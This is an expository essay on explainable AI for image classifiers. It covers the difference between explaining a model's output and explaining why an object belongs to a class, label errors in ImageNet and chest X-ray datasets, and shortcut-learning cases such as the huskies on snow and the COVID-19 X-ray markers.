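# Explaining an Image Classifier's Decisions and Explaining Why Objects Belong to a Class

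## Two questions about a classified image

An image classifier is a trained function that takes an image and returns a class, or a probability for each class. The calculation inside a modern classifier is too large for a person to follow, so the field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops methods to explain its outputs. People who ask for an explanation of a classified image may want to know either what led the classifier to its output or why the object in the picture belongs to its class.

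Suppose a classifier that sorts cows from camels is given a photo of a cow in a desert and returns "camel". One question is, "Why did the classifier return 'camel'?" The answer might be that the classifier responds to sand. This is an explanation of the model, which describes what led the classifier to its output. Another question is, "Why is this animal a cow?" The answer might mention the animal's parents, or its horns and level back, but it will not mention sand. This is an explanation of the class, which describes why an object belongs to the class or how an observer can tell members from non-members.

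Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, credit several earlier writers with asking whether XAI aims to explain the model or the real-world phenomenon behind it. The default is to explain the model. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, says that what needs explaining in current machine learning is an output or the workings that produced it. Many scientists who use these methods nevertheless hope to learn about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe this hope as understanding *with* the model rather than understanding *of* the model, a distinction they take from the philosopher Emily Sullivan.

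### What a wrong output settles

When a classifier is right, the two questions are easy to confuse, because "Why camel?" can mean either one. The difference is clearer when the output is wrong. According to Belnap and Steel's definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on questions, a question presupposes whatever must be true for it to have a correct answer. "Why did the classifier return 'camel'?" presupposes that the classifier returned "camel", which it did. "Why is this animal a camel?" has no correct answer, because it presupposes that the animal is a camel, and learning more about the animal or the classifier won't change that.

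The philosophy of explanation supports the same conclusion. Páez describes the traditional condition, which he attributes to Carl Hempel, that an explanation is factive, meaning that both the explaining statement and the statement being explained must be true. The classifier's output is a real event with causes that can be explained, but the cow is not a camel, so nobody can explain why it is one. Páez doubts that opaque classifiers often allow a true explaining statement, because nobody can trace a particular decision of a deep neural network to particular causal paths in its hidden layers. He thinks the field should aim for understanding, which useful approximations can provide. The argument from the desert cow holds even if he is right, because it relies only on the requirement that the statement being explained be true.

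The two questions can have different answers even when the classifier is right. Suppose the animal on the same sand is a camel, and the classifier returns "camel" by the same calculation. Both questions' presuppositions are now true, but the sand still explains only the output, not why the animal is a camel.

### Membership and recognition

"Why is this animal a cow?" can itself mean either "What makes this animal a cow?" or "What lets an observer recognize it as one?"

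The standard biological answer is that an animal belongs to its species by descent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*, an organism belongs to its species because it is part of a lineage. Resemblance can mislead, as it can in a family, where a son's best friend may look just like him but be unrelated, the entry notes. Biologists are also unlikely to find a trait that all the members of a species have and no other organism has. Mutation and random drift can remove a trait from some members. Common ancestry and similar habitats can give the same trait to other species, which is how both primates and pandas have opposable thumbs.

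Philosophers and biologists dispute much of this. Biologists have more than twenty definitions of "species". Richard Boyd, a philosopher, treats a species as a cluster of stable similarities and the mechanisms that maintain them, such as interbreeding. He uses similarity rather than genealogy to decide what counts as the same species. Michael Devitt argues that citing relations between organisms cannot answer what he calls the taxon question, "Why is organism O a member of species S?", because it only raises the question of why the other organisms are members. He thinks the answer must cite intrinsic properties. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry responds that biologists first need the lineage to work out which intrinsic mechanisms go with which species.

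Under all of these positions, the ground an animal stands on does not make it a camel. Even the ecological definition, which ties a species to its niche, is about how a whole lineage lives, not where one animal was when it was photographed. Membership in other kinds of classes depends on other things. A cup, for example, may well be a cup because its function is to hold liquid.

An observer seldom knows a cow's pedigree, so they recognize it by its horns, outline and hump. In *The Classical View*, the psychologists Smith and Medin (1981) similarly distinguish the core of a concept from its identification procedure. They suggest that perceptual features probably belong to the identification procedure, while the core may consist of abstract, relational or functional features. One of their examples shows that even a sign that never fails can lie outside the core. If no bachelor wore a wedding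 band, the missing band would be as true of every bachelor as being unmarried, but only being unmarried would make a man a bachelor. In the same way, if every camel on earth stood on sand and every cow on grass, an observer could tell them apart by the ground without error, but standing on sand would not make an animal a camel.

People ordinarily distinguish between belonging to a category and looking like a member of it. Their quick judgments fit a comparison with a prototype, a typical member of the category, but their more considered judgments do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) reports that when a researcher describes a dog that surgery has altered to look like a raccoon, most people, including children, answer that it is still a dog. It is unsettled what makes up a conceptual core, the part of a concept that is supposed to guide these considered judgments.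 If it is a definition, the old difficulty of finding definitions returns, and some theorists would give up the notion of a concept altogether. That dispute is about how people represent cows and doesn't affect the difference between being a cow and looking like one.

Biologists draw a similar distinction. Kevin de Queiroz holds that species are separately evolving lineages, and that properties such as reproductive isolation are "operational criteria" for telling one species from another. His critics answer that the rival definitions of species pick out different kinds of lineage, so biologists who disagree about them are disagreeing about more than evidence.

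An image classifier's input is pixels, which do not show an animal's descent. The classifier can therefore be at best a good recognizer, and a complete and correct explanation of it could at best show how to recognize a cow, not what makes an animal a cow.

### From the animal to the explanation

Six links lead from the animal to the explanation: object, photograph, label, training data, trained classifier and explanation.

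The object is the animal itself, with its parentage, body and location. Its true class is the class it actually belongs to, whatever anyone records or a classifier returns. A photograph shows only some of this. A load on a camel's back can hide the hump, for example, and the photograph also includes the ground around the animal. Somebody then gives the photograph a label, which is the class recorded for it in a dataset. The label can differ from the true class, as when a tired annotator labels a camel "cow".

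Whoever collects the labeled photographs that make up the training data also decides, often without meaning to, which backgrounds appear with which animals. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training set in which the cows stand in meadows and the camels in deserts. Training adjusts the classifier so that its outputs match the labels, and with photographs like these it can match them by detecting sand as well as by detecting a hump. An explanation method then produces an account of what the trained classifier computes. The photograph of the desert cow was not in the training data, and the classifier receives it only after training.

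Oh and Jin use a shorter chain and some notation. Let *f* be the true function from inputs to classes, *h* the trained model that approximates *f*, and *g* the explanation, which approximates *h*. If *x* is the photograph of the desert cow, then *f*(*x*) is "cow" and *h*(*x*) is "camel". Reliability is how well *h* matches *f* in the conditions where people use the classifier. Faithfulness is how correctly *g* reports what *h* computes, regardless of the true class. "The classifier responded to the sand" may therefore be a faithful explanation even if the classifier performs very badly in deserts, and an explanation of a classifier that is right everywhere may still be false.

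Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis about text rather than images, notes that a fluent and persuasive explanation can miss the computations that influenced the output. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models.

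Many explanation methods for images are feature attributions, which give each input feature a score for its part in an output. *What You See is What You Classify*, by Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, defines the goal of attribution as associating regions of the input image with the model's decisions, and distinguishes this from finding causal or structural relationships between inputs and outputs. When the features are pixels, a heatmap over the image, called a saliency map, can display the scores. *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization*, by Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2020), describes a saliency map as conveying how much each pixel contributed to the network's decision.

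Researchers disagree about whether a saliency map is an explanation. Schirris and colleagues think it is only a measurement. They compare it to the view of a mitochondrion, a structure inside cells, through a nineteenth-century microscope. It looked like a striped jellybean, which revealed nothing about its role in energy production. They reserve "explanation" for a hypothesis in ordinary language about what the model does, from which a person can predict its outputs. On this view, a map with a bright patch over the sand is a clue, and the explanation is the sentence "this classifier separates deserts from meadows and ignores the animal". That sentence is open to criticism, since anyone can test it on a picture of a camel in a meadow, and it does not depend on the authority of the person who proposes it. It is also hard to vary, because it no longer predicts anything if "meadow" is replaced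 with "airplane".

There are good reasons for this stricter usage, but most papers call the maps themselves explanations. Under either usage, both the map and the sentence are about the classifier.

### Explanation and justification

A person who defends an output may be justifying it rather than explaining it. Freiesleben and König distinguish the actual reasons for a decision, which explain it, from good reasons for the decision, which justify it. The good reasons need not be the ones that produced the output. In the image of the camel on the sand, "it has a hump" is a good reason to call the animal a camel, but if the classifier responded only to sand, the hump played no part in producing the output. The mismatch is greater for the desert cow. There is a full explanation of why the classifier returned "camel", but the visible features of the animal's body justify "cow".

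Good reasons for an output usually come from knowledge of the class, so it is easy to justify the output when somebody asked for an explanation of the model. For example, a program with no access to the classifier could write a sentence about humps after every "camel" output. Freiesleben and König concede that people often justify their actions without giving, or even knowing, their actual reasons. But they don't accept this as an excuse for XAI, which they think should aim for explanations faithful to the process that led to the decision.

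### Four cases

A classifier's output can be right or wrong, and the features it is based on may or may not distinguish the classes in the world. The table has one example of each combination. The zebu in the lower-left cell is a type of domestic cattle with a hump over its shoulders.

| | The features distinguish cows from camels | The features do not distinguish them |
|---|---|---|
| **Right output** | A camel in a zoo; the classifier returns "camel" because of the hump | A cow in a meadow; the classifier returns "cow" because of the grass |
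| **Wrong output** | A zebu; the classifier returns "camel" because of the hump | A cow in a desert; the classifier returns "camel" because of the sand |

How well a feature distinguishes camels from cows is a matter of degree. Camels live in deserts more often than cows do, so sand is some evidence of a camel even outside the dataset. But a hump remains reliable when the animals swap habitats, and sand does not. Researchers call a feature like sand a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in a dataset but fails to predict the class when conditions change.

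The explanation of the model's decision about the zoo camel could also teach someone who had never seen a camel what to look for. The meadow cow is the case most likely to mislead, because the output is right and the explanation may be faithful, yet a reader who took it as a lesson about cows would learn to look for grass. The zebu shows that an error can occur even when the feature is well chosen. A hump separates camels from most cattle in any landscape, and the way to correct the zebu error is to use other features as well, such as the shape of the head and neck.

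A test score cannot distinguish the zoo camel from the meadow cow, since it counts both as correct. If the test photographs come from the same places as the training photographs, they may not include a desert cow that would lower the score. Schirris and colleagues say their cow-camel classifier may do well on an internal validation set and then fail on images from elsewhere. To tell the two correct outputs apart, an investigator needs a faithful explanation of the model and some knowledge of cows and camels. The explanation can identify grass as the feature that mattered, but the investigator must already know that a cow does not have to be on grass to be a cow.

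## What a classifier is trained to match

Training begins with a set of photographs and their labels. The classifier computes an output for a photograph, and a formula called a loss function computes a number, the loss, that is higher the worse the output matches the label. The training program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many times across the whole set. The developers then test the classifier on labeled photographs that they held back from training. No step checks the labels against the animals photographed, so if an annotator labeled a camel "cow", the loss is lower when the classifier returns "cow".

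The usual theory assumes that all these photographs come from one distribution, which fixes how often each combination of image and label occurs. If X is an image and Y its label, P(Y = y | X = x) is the probability that an image with content x carries the label y. *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) lists, for several loss functions, the ideal predictor, which is the one with the lowest expected loss over the distribution.

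The simplest loss function is 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. A classifier that returns class y for image x has an expected loss of 1 − P(Y = y | X = x), so the ideal classifier returns the class with the highest P(Y = y | X = x).

Classifiers that return a probability for each class are usually trained to minimize log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the recorded label. The ideal output is then P(Y | X). If 83% of the images with content x carry the label "camel", returning 0.83 for "camel" gives a lower average loss than returning 0.70 or 0.95. Freiesleben and colleagues state this result for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Expected log loss equals this divergence plus an amount that the classifier cannot affect, so the same output minimizes both.

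### The best possible classifier and the desert cow

A short calculation gives the ideal output for the cow in the desert. Suppose the distribution has equal numbers of cows and camels, and every label is correct. A desert appears in 95% of the camel photographs and 5% of the cow photographs. The animal's shape, as far as the photograph shows it, is four times as common among cows as among camels. Suppose also that shape and background are independent within each class, so that a cow in a desert looks no more like a camel than a cow in a meadow does. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) relies on the same assumption for what it calls stable and unstable features, which here would be the shape and the background. The odds then multiply:

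odds of "cow" = 1 × 4 × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.21

P("cow") = 0.21 / 1.21 ≈ 0.17

With a background that is equally common for both animals, the odds would be 4 to 1 and the probability 0.80.

Under 0-1 loss, the ideal classifier therefore returns "camel" for this cow. Under log loss, it returns 0.17 for "cow", which matches the distribution, because of every 23 photographs with this shape and a desert, 19 show camels and 4 show cows. A classifier that ignored the sand and returned 0.80 for "cow" on all 23 would have an average log loss of 1.37 instead of 0.46. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* notes that no classifier can be more accurate than one that always picks the most probable class. More photographs from the same places would therefore not correct the error about this cow.

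A faithful explanation of this output has to mention the desert, even though nothing went wrong in training and all the labels were right. Replacing the sand with an uninformative background changes the output to "cow". The shape counted against "camel", so it cannot explain why the classifier chose that label.

The same thing happens with more general features. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) finds that the optimal linear classifier for one environment uses environmental features whenever they are informative about the label. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) represents each image by two numbers, a core feature z_c and a spurious feature z_s, such as the background. Each follows a bell curve with the same spread, and their averages are +μ_c and +μ_s for one class and −μ_c and −μ_s for the other. The optimal score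 is μ_s z_s + μ_c z_c. Each feature's weight depends only on how far apart its averages are for the two classes, not on whether it belongs to the object. For images of the first class with the second class's typical background, the average score falls from μ_c² + μ_s² to μ_c² − μ_s². If the background is the stronger feature, this average is negative and the classifier gets most of those images wrong.

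A good classifier does not always need the background. The sand favors "camel" by 19 to 1, so a shape that favored "cow" by more than 19 to 1 would outweigh it. A sharp side view that favored "cow" by 1,000 to 1 would give "cow" a probability of 0.98 even in the desert, and if the shape identified the animal with certainty, the sand would not change the ideal classifier's output. Backgrounds matter most when the view of the animal is poor. Experiments are needed to find out how much a real classifier relies on them, since training only approximates the ideal.

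The ideal output also depends on where the photographers went. If they took new photographs with half of each species on sand, it would be 0.80 for the same cow. Medical datasets show how much a change of distribution can matter in practice. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports tests of classifiers on chest X-rays from the hospital that supplied their training data and from other hospitals. Each classifier's score was the probability that it rates a random positive image higher than a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. One network trained on a Spanish dataset scored 0.944 on other images from that dataset and 0.646 on images from Stanford. The hospitals' images differ, and the way they were labeled may differ too.

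### Errors in the labels

The calculation for the desert cow assumed perfect labels. With imperfect labels, P(Y = "cow" | X = x) is the probability that the animal is a cow labeled correctly plus the probability that it is a camel labeled incorrectly. If annotators mislabel 10% of each species at random, the ideal output for the desert cow rises from 0.17 to 0.24. Random errors like these pull the probabilities toward one half but don't change which class is more probable.

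Systematic errors are worse. If annotators label 60% of zebus (humped cattle) as camels, the ideal classifier returns "camel" for every zebu. It would score 60% on zebus in a test labeled by the same annotators, while a classifier that recognized them all as cattle would score 40%.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm used a trained model's predictions to flag examples that were likely to have the wrong label. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest datasets, and an example counted as an error if fewer than three of the five saw the recorded class in it. On average, an estimated 3.3% or more of the labels in each set were wrong. One of the ten was the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000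 photographs in 1,000 classes and is a standard test for image classifiers. The workers confirmed errors in 2,916 of its labels, or 5.8%, but they saw only flagged images. Experts who checked a sample of the unflagged images found label problems in 16%, and Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the full figure was closer to 20%.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated all 50,000 images from scratch. They trained seven annotators, who studied related classes together, wrote working definitions and drew a box around each object that a viewer notices at once. The annotators could use suggestions from detection and classification models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including the labels on the 3.8% of images that show none of the 1,000 classes.

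Much of the difference between 12% and 20% comes from what was counted. The experts in the 2021 audit included images for which the recorded label and another label were both right, and without these their figure would be roughly 9%. The 12% also depends on how Volkov and colleagues handled classes whose names did not fit their pictures. They preferred to rename the class rather than discard the pictures. The class "tiger cat", for example, contains striped tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. A classifier that returns "tiger cat" matches the photographs the dataset filed under that name, which may not be what a reader takes the words to mean.

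Even careful audits differ on particular images. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the new annotations with a relabeling from 2020 and found that they agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images. The original labels' error rate is 11.1% according to the new annotations and 15.7% according to the 2020 relabeling. An audited label is better evidence of the true class than the original label, but it can still be wrong.

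There is some evidence that classifiers learn the labeling errors. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 classifiers on the ImageNet images whose labels the crowd workers had corrected. The classifier that agreed best with the original, wrong labels ranked 29th on the corrected ones, and the one that had ranked last came first. The method may account for part of this reversal, because one particular network suggested each corrected label before people confirmed it, which favors similar networks. Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking on the whole test set.

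Volkov and colleagues found a similar pattern. On images with one class present and a correct original label, EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, was right 96.9% of the time, and GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, 80.9%. Where the original label was wrong, EVA-02 was right 35.6% of the time and GPT-5.4 46.1%. We would expect this if EVA-02 had learned quirks in the dataset's labeling along with its classes. However, the annotators had seen suggestions from general-purpose models, which may have biased the new labels toward those models' answers.

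Classifiers also resist some wrong labels. Guo collected the 1,892 images for which none of 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet returned the recorded label. Of those with a clear re-annotation, 61% had a wrong label. For 71%, at least one of the 66 returned a class that the re-annotators found in the picture, so a person who asks why that classifier failed is wrong to assume that it did. But the wrongly labeled images in this set make up only about a fifth of all the wrongly labeled ones. For the other four-fifths, at least one classifier returned the wrong label, though with 66 classifiers some matches would occur by chance. Both results fit the theory, in which an ideal classifier ignores scattered mistakes and reproduces regular ones.

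### One label for several objects

A label can be correct and still leave out most of what a photograph shows. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes how ImageNet's makers searched the internet for images of a class and then asked annotators whether the class was present. An annotator could confirm that a picture contained a computer mouse even if it also contained a keyboard or a desk. For 10,000 of the images, *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) instead asked annotators to select all the relevant labels from a short list of candidates.

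Volkov and colleagues found objects or labels from more than one class in 33.3% of the validation images, compared with 11.0% to 21.6% in four earlier efforts. They attribute the higher figure to their original instruction to label every visible object, which they later relaxed. In one image labeled "computer mouse", they also labeled a keyboard, a desk, a phone, a sweatshirt, a T-shirt and a window shade.

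In such cases, the recorded label usually depends on the search query that found the picture, not on the picture's contents. For a photograph of a cluttered desk, the ideal probability of "computer mouse" is the share of similar photographs that came from a search for computer mice. The answer to "Why did the classifier return 'mouse' and not 'desk'?" may therefore be mostly about how people collected the dataset.

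### Labels from medical reports

The labels in large collections of chest X-rays usually come from software that reads the radiologists' reports. Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, checked the labels for an enlarged heart in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital. Radiologists with access to the reports reviewed 2,160 studies and found an enlarged heart in 1,080 of them. The dataset's labels recorded it in 14 of those 1,080, or 1.3%.

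The software had mostly read the reports correctly. Of the 1,066 missed cases, 1,011 had reports that did not mention an enlarged heart, and 55 had reports that denied one. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues suggest that reports in acute care focus on the patient's immediate problem and leave out stable or chronic findings. Because they selected the studies so that half would show an enlarged heart, their results do not give the share of wrong labels in the whole collection. Agreement was better for fluid around the lungs and for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, than for an enlarged heart.

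A classifier trained on these labels comes closer to the ideal as it gets better at predicting whether a report will mention an enlarged heart. If radiologists mention an enlarged heart more readily when the lungs also contain fluid, the ideal output will rise with the fluid even if the heart stays the same size. A faithful explanation would then cite the fluid, which would be informative about how radiologists write reports but could mislead a student who wanted to know what an enlarged heart looks like.

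Labels made from the image alone have a different weakness. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, had two radiologists label 650 X-rays from Cambridge without seeing the reports, and the 650 reports without seeing the X-rays. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images. Across twelve conditions, 59% of the positive findings in the images were negative in the reports, and 40% of the positive findings in the reports were negative in the images.

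When the image labels and the report differ, the report is not necessarily wrong. The senior radiologist told Fytas and colleagues that many disagreements arose because the annotators did not have the patient's history. Radiologists use that history to decide, for example, whether to call a pale area consolidation, in which something fills the lung's air spaces, or only "lung opacity", a broader term. Consolidation may come from infection, fluid or bleeding, so even an agreed finding is not yet a confirmed diagnosis.

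Having more radiologists label each image doesn't remove the problem. In a test set of 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists labeled independently, all five found atelectasis in 32 and all five ruled it out in 200, according to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026). They didn't all agree on the other 268. A majority vote would give each of those images a single label, but that label might not match the patient's true condition.

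### Classes that a photograph does not settle

Sometimes annotators rely on information that is not in the picture. Volkov and colleagues found a photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper". To anyone but an expert, this snake looks almost identical to the American sidewinder, because the two species evolved similar forms separately. The annotators decided on "sidewinder" and confirmed it with a reverse image search that traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. An expert might have identified the snake from the picture alone.

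A harder case is a pair of photographs of white cream on skin. In one, the person has stripes on their face and the background looks like a festival, so the cream is probably body paint. In the other, a woman in a bikini and a sun hat is on a beach, so the cream is probably sunscreen. Volkov and colleagues concede that the cream could be either one in each picture, and that the context allows only an educated guess.

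The annotators used the beach here much as the ideal classifier used the desert. Neither a person nor a classifier can do better given only the photograph, and P(Y | X) would stay between 0 and 1 even if every label were correct. The cream is sunscreen because of its ingredients and purpose, which an annotator could learn only by asking the woman or reading the bottle.

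## Shortcuts that hold only in the dataset

The desert and the beach are real evidence, even if they can mislead. Other features predict a label only because of how the pictures were collected. For example, PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection for training and testing classifiers, contains 9,963 photographs that a program gathered from the website Flickr. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark, so within this collection a line of text in the corner was evidence of a horse.

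A feature like this becomes a shortcut when a classifier learns to use it. An ideal classifier uses any feature that adds information about the label, as in the desert cow example. But if two features each predict every training label perfectly, the labels give no reason to prefer either, and a classifier may learn to use whichever is easier to compute.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, built a small dataset that shows this. Each image contained one or two crosses, and the number determined the class. Each of the 500 training images also had a small box in a bottom corner, on the left for one cross and on the right for two. A classifier could therefore match every training label by counting crosses, which could appear anywhere, or by checking a corner. In the test images, the boxes were in the opposite corners.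 An ordinary neural network quickly learned to use the box, and its AUC on the test images was 0. AUC is the ranking score used in the chest X-ray tests from Spain and Stanford. Guessing gets 0.5, and 0 means that the classifier ranked every pair of images from different classes in the wrong order.

A test on held-back images from the same source does not expose such a shortcut. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give an example with text. They trained a classifier to tell online newsgroup posts about Christianity from those about atheism, and it got 94.0% of the held-back posts right. But the word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A second version, trained after people had removed many features of this kind, scored only 88.6% on the held-back posts. On web pages about the same two subjects, the first version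 scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%, so a developer who looked only at the held-back posts would have picked the worse classifier.

Researchers often call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that Hans relied on his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face. Removing the suspected cue is also a good way to test a classifier.

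### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, a method that can explain any classifier without access to its internal calculation. For an image, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, grays out random combinations of patches, and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts those outputs based on which patches are visible. The patches with the largest positive weights are the explanation.

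Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made a bad classifier to test whether such explanations help people notice a shortcut. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a simple classifier on these photographs using features from an early layer of a Google image network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's color or pose.

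Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning first saw ten photographs with the classifier's outputs. The classifier was right on eight and wrong on two, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw LIME's explanations for the same ten photographs and answered again.

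| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a feature it might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but the conditions were favorable. The two errors already suggested snow, and almost half the students had thought of it before they saw an explanation. All 27 students saw the explanations, so we can't tell how many would have thought of snow on a second look without them. The classifier also relied on a single feature that was large, visible and easy to name. The experiment shows that people can recognize a shortcut like that when an explanation highlights it. Because Ribeiro and colleagues built the shortcut into the classifier, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary classifiers have such shortcuts.

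### Source tags on horse pictures

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep neural network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both had excellent test accuracy on PASCAL VOC 2007 classes such as "horse", "car" and "train". Some of the horse pictures had text on them that nobody had planted.

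Lapuschkin and colleagues made heatmaps for both with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backward through the calculation from the classifier's output, dividing the output among the pixels so that their scores add up to it. On some horse pictures, the neural network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was brightest in the lower left corner, where there was a source tag. About one in five horse pictures had a tag, and researchers had used the collection for years without noticing.

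The heatmap alone would have been weak evidence, so Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures made the Fisher vector classifier's output for "horse" much weaker but hardly changed the neural network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's output from "car" to "horse".

People can inspect only a limited number of heatmaps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that sorts all the heatmaps for a class into groups with similar patterns. It found four groups for the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. The heatmaps in one group highlighted the horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The other two groups highlighted the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

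The program also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had done well on the horses. The network accepts only square images, so the developers padded the edges of other pictures. The padding around airplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an airplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. When they later changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly.

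These two cases are the best evidence that explanations can reveal a shortcut nobody suspected. The padding also shows that experts can miss a shortcut that appears in the heatmaps they are looking at.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported classifiers that accurately detected the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained classifiers the same way to find out what the classifiers learned.

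In the usual training data, the positive X-rays were 408 images from publications and websites, and the negative ones came from a collection of 112,120 images from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering, therefore predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues found that their classifiers did very well on held-back images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

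DeGrave and colleagues checked some other possible reasons for the drop in performance. Simpler classifiers lost as much. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some infected patients might have had X-rays that looked normal, but the drop remained when only cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 were counted. They also trained classifiers on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative X-rays came from the same region. These classifiers also did well on images from their own source and poorly on images from the other. The positive and negative Spanish images still differed, since the positive ones came from several hospitals and the negative ones from one, and the two sets were from different periods.

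Saliency maps gave some idea of what the classifiers used. Some highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. Many also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. DeGrave and colleagues then trained a second kind of network to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones, and vice versa. It changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also often added or removed the letters and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite label.

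The most direct evidence came from editing the X-rays by hand. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, multiplying the negative image's predicted odds by about a million. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's output more than the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's output more. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative X-ray, where they tended to be in the positive ones, also raised the predicted odds.

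DeGrave and colleagues warn against treating the performance that remained in Spain as real skill at detecting the disease. A network can also recognize a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam at a new hospital. If more men than women had the disease at both places, a classifier could score above chance in both by detecting men. Differences in the patients' position also carried over between the two datasets. Since half of the original performance was lost and some of the rest could come from features like these, they conclude that only a minority of the original performance came from signs of COVID-19. This assumes that shortcuts caused the whole loss, which their checks make likely but can't prove.

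A systematic review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models for reading such images, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason. The way people assemble a dataset affects the shortcuts it contains. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes testing COVID-19 datasets with "shortcut detectives", models that each detect one property, such as sharpness. If a detective can separate the positive from the negative images, a classifier could use that property as a shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. This method tests the data before anyone explains a classifier, but it finds only shortcuts that someone has built a detective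 for.

### Reversing the correlation on purpose

When a classifier does worse at a new hospital, many things have changed at once, whereas a controlled test keeps the objects and changes only what accompanies them. The Ferrari with a source tag is a small example of such a test. For ordinary photographs, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Xiao and colleagues (2020) as evidence that deep networks easily base their outputs on the background behind an object.

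Viviano and colleagues ran a test of this kind on real X-rays, with the hospital as the background. Their classifiers had to detect an enlarged heart in images from a Spanish and an American collection. In one version, 90% of the training patients with an enlarged heart came from the Spanish collection, and 90% of those in the test set came from the American one. In another, both collections supplied equal shares of sick and healthy patients for training and testing. An ordinary network had an AUC of 0.93 when hospital and disease were unrelated, and 0.70 when their correlation was reversed between training and testing.

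The effect was larger for pneumonia, where the shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam through the body. The AUC was 0.76 when direction and disease were unrelated and 0.20 when the correlation was reversed. Guessing would give 0.5. At 0.20, the classifier relied so heavily on the beam's direction that it usually rated healthy patients as more likely to have pneumonia than sick ones.

These reversals are much more extreme than most real differences between hospitals, so the scores do not predict how well a classifier would perform in practice. But because Viviano and colleagues controlled the correlation, the comparison is much clearer evidence of a shortcut than an ordinary drop in accuracy.

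### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

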